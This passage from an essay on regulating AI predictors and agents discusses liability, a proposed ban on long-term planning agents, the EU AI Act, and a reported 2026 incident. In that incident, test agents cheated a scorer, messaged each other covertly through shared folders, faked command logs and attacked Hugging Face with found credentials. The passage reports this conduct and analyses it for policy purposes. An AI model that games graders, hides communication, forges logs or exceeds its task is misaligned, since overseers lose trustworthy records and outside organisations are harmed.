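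Further training is a particular risk. Cohen thinks a model that only imitates people may have much greater abilities than its outputs show, and that someone might unlock them by retraining it towards another objective, though he is unsure how easy this would be. Someone could also retrain a predictor that has learned a great deal about the world.

Secrecy hinders safety research, though. vigji could test Olmo 3 for reward-seeking only because the model's developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need similar access to a disinterested predictor to check whether its training had ignored consequences. The owner could invite auditors to work on its premises, which is safer than publication but lets the owner choose the auditors and what they examine.

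Even perfect security would not stop the owner from running the predictor as an agent. It would also leave the owner with sole control of the predictor, which was Bostrom's worry about oracles.

### Making someone pay for the damage

Liability could reach owners as well as customers. If a company has to pay for the harm its agents do, it has a reason to use them less or more carefully. Suppose agents have a yearly probability $p$ of causing damage $D$, a court holds the company responsible with probability $q$, and the company has assets $W$. It can expect to pay

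$$p\,q\,\min(D,W).$$

For example, let $p$ be 1%, $q$ be 50%, $D$ be \$1 trillion and $W$ be \$100 billion. The agents cause \$10 billion of expected damage a year, but the company expects to pay only \$0.5 billion of that. If agents add \$3 billion to its yearly profit, it will run them. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms that people can trace, such as a deleted database, and worst for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would help cover damage beyond the company's assets, if an insurer would accept the risk.

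Lawmakers or courts also have to decide who is liable when a customer builds the loop. If only the customer is liable, the predictor's owner has little reason to look for loops. If the owner is liable too, it has a reason to impose the limits described above, but it may refuse cautious customers whose use it cannot easily check.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

Courts usually act after the damage is done, so some researchers want the law to stop dangerous agents before anyone builds them. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose this for *long-term planning agents* in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They define such an agent, as Cohen discussed in the interview, as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

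Cohen and colleagues argue that a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people's control over that reward if they might withhold it. Other long-term planners have a similar incentive to deceive people and resist control. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test could behave well until it ends, and giving the agent a real opportunity to escape would be reckless. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and their abstract mentions mandatory reporting.

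A regulator would need to identify "sufficiently capable" systems without testing them. Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power and kind of training that would produce them. He would exempt models below a computing threshold, as well as models that only imitate people, however capable those imitators are. He did not expect the boundary to be precise, so the ban would stop some harmless systems, and he wanted governments to relax it as the science improved.

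The definition fits an agent trained by reinforcement learning quite well. It also fits Karnofsky's tool, which ranks plans and leaves people to carry them out. But a strict predictor neither produces nor ranks plans, so it falls outside the definition until someone puts it in a loop.

At that point the whole system fits the definition, but the only new part is the loop, a short program that a programmer could write in an afternoon. Controls on chips would not stop people from adding it, because that requires no further training of the model. The law could treat every sufficiently capable predictor as a component of a banned agent, but that would also ban predictors run without a loop, which are the safer alternative. It could instead apply only to finished systems, but then regulators would have to find the loops. It seems more workable to combine the two approaches by requiring owners of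 very capable predictors to control access, and anyone who runs one as an agent to have a licence. This would still depend on the imperfect monitoring described above.

Regulators could instead look at what a system does when it runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes rules based on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously, because training compute doesn't reflect the abilities a model gains from more computation during use. This approach covers a predictor run as an agent through a simple scaffold. But if a licence were required after 50 unapproved actions, a developer could request a perfunctory approval after every 49 actions, or put a thousand commands in one script and count it as a single action.

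### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union has no rule of this kind in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce those models' risks.

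These duties apply whether or not a model is an agent. The Act's definition of an AI system, as adopted in 2024, lists predictions among the possible outputs, alongside content, recommendations and decisions. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A model's autonomy and access to tools matter only as factors the Commission can weigh when deciding whether to classify other models as posing systemic risk.

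The Act would therefore impose much the same duties on the owner of a very large general predictor as on the owner of an agent of the same size. The predictor's owner might find the risk assessment easier to write, but would gain little else under the Act by choosing prediction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages.

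OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents that were looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages by creating folders. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

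Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaws. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. About 700 agents joined an attack on the platform, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

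The agents' main motive was to learn about the scorer, a motive similar to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid producing that motive. But if a predictor trained this way were run in a loop with the goal of getting a high score, the training would not stop it from trying to read the scorer's code, because reading the code really would make a high score more likely. A guardrail might block the attempt.

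The incident also shows weaknesses in the controls described earlier. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so no customer limit or licence applied. The agents had minimal permission to install software, and they used it to communicate. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had faked the records of commands, so monitors cannot rely on logs that an agent can alter. A predictor's owner would have more reliable records, because it logs the questions on its own servers.

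METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's investigation would not cover the company's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could redact non-public information. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Iowa's attorney general announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the attack (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Alabama then began its own investigation under consumer protection law.

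California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misleading the public about it. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. The state is also seeking civil penalties under its unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Neither the nuisance claim nor the unfair competition claim depends on whether the product is an agent.

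California is suing OpenAI and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The European case could test the law's reach more directly. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models also got out of a test and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December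 that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. An owner that ran a predictor as an agent only inside its own laboratory could claim the same exemption.

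It is too early to know whether liability changes what companies build. OpenAI paused some training in August, after the states' letter but before California sued or the Commission sent its requests. Fear of liability may have contributed, but so may the danger itself and the embarrassment. OpenAI released another agent in November, so any effect so far has been on how it tests agents rather than whether it sells them.

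For a company with \$30 billion in yearly sales, the maximum European fine of 3% would be \$0.9 billion. In the earlier game between two companies, selling agents was worth an extra \$2–3 billion a year, so the fine alone would not change either company's choice. Losing access to the European market might change it, and so might having to give up the profits, as California requires, because that penalty grows with the company's gain.

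### Microsoft's voluntary code

Companies can also set rules for themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

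A model that followed the last rule would have given up on an impossible ExploitGym task. But the code regulates how agents behave and does not commit Microsoft to building predictors. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models would follow it. The company can rewrite the code if following it becomes expensive, and rivals don't have to adopt it.

### Public money for a predictor

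Public funding can create an owner that doesn't need to sell agents. LawZero started in 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C\$300 million. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, puts the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders and has a plan to secure "billions more". He doubts that governments will regulate frontier AI companies in time.

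Lambert describes a training run for the model Beam in which pretraining and reinforcement learning together took about 11 million chip-hours. At an assumed \$3 per chip-hour, that comes to about \$33 million, so \$200 million would pay for about six such runs, with nothing left for staff or data. Leading laboratories spend far more than the price of one run because they also pay for many smaller experiments and for serving customers. LawZero can probably afford a serious demonstration, but it would need the additional billions to keep up with the companies' best models for several years.

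Public ownership removes the pressure from shareholders, but governments have their own reasons, including military ones, to want agents. Governments could reduce this risk by making funding conditional on rules about who may use the predictor and who controls its weights. These rules would be most credible if no single government could change them.

### Would the predictor improve other people's agents?

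One objection to funding LawZero at all is that its work would help developers build better agents, since a predictor that can check an agent's actions can also help choose them. Even if LawZero sold only guardrails, these could make companies more willing to let agents run unsupervised, as Anthropic's automated check did.

Supporters can reply that companies are building agents anyway, and that those agents already contain powerful predictors. A disinterested predictor would at least have no hidden goals of its own, and using it as a guardrail could stop some attacks like the one on Hugging Face. This reply is convincing as long as LawZero's predictor is weaker than the companies' models, because it would then add little to their agents. But a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and a predictor that capable would also be worth stealing or converting into an agent.

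LawZero could reduce this problem by selling a narrower service. Customers would submit a proposed action for the server to check against a fixed list of harms, and the server would return only "allow" or "block". A theatre could not use these answers to sell tickets, because unsold seats would not be among the listed harms. An attacker could still keep changing a plan until the server allowed it, so LawZero would have to watch for repeated attempts. The narrower service would also withhold the forecasts that make a general predictor useful to doctors, scientists and governments.
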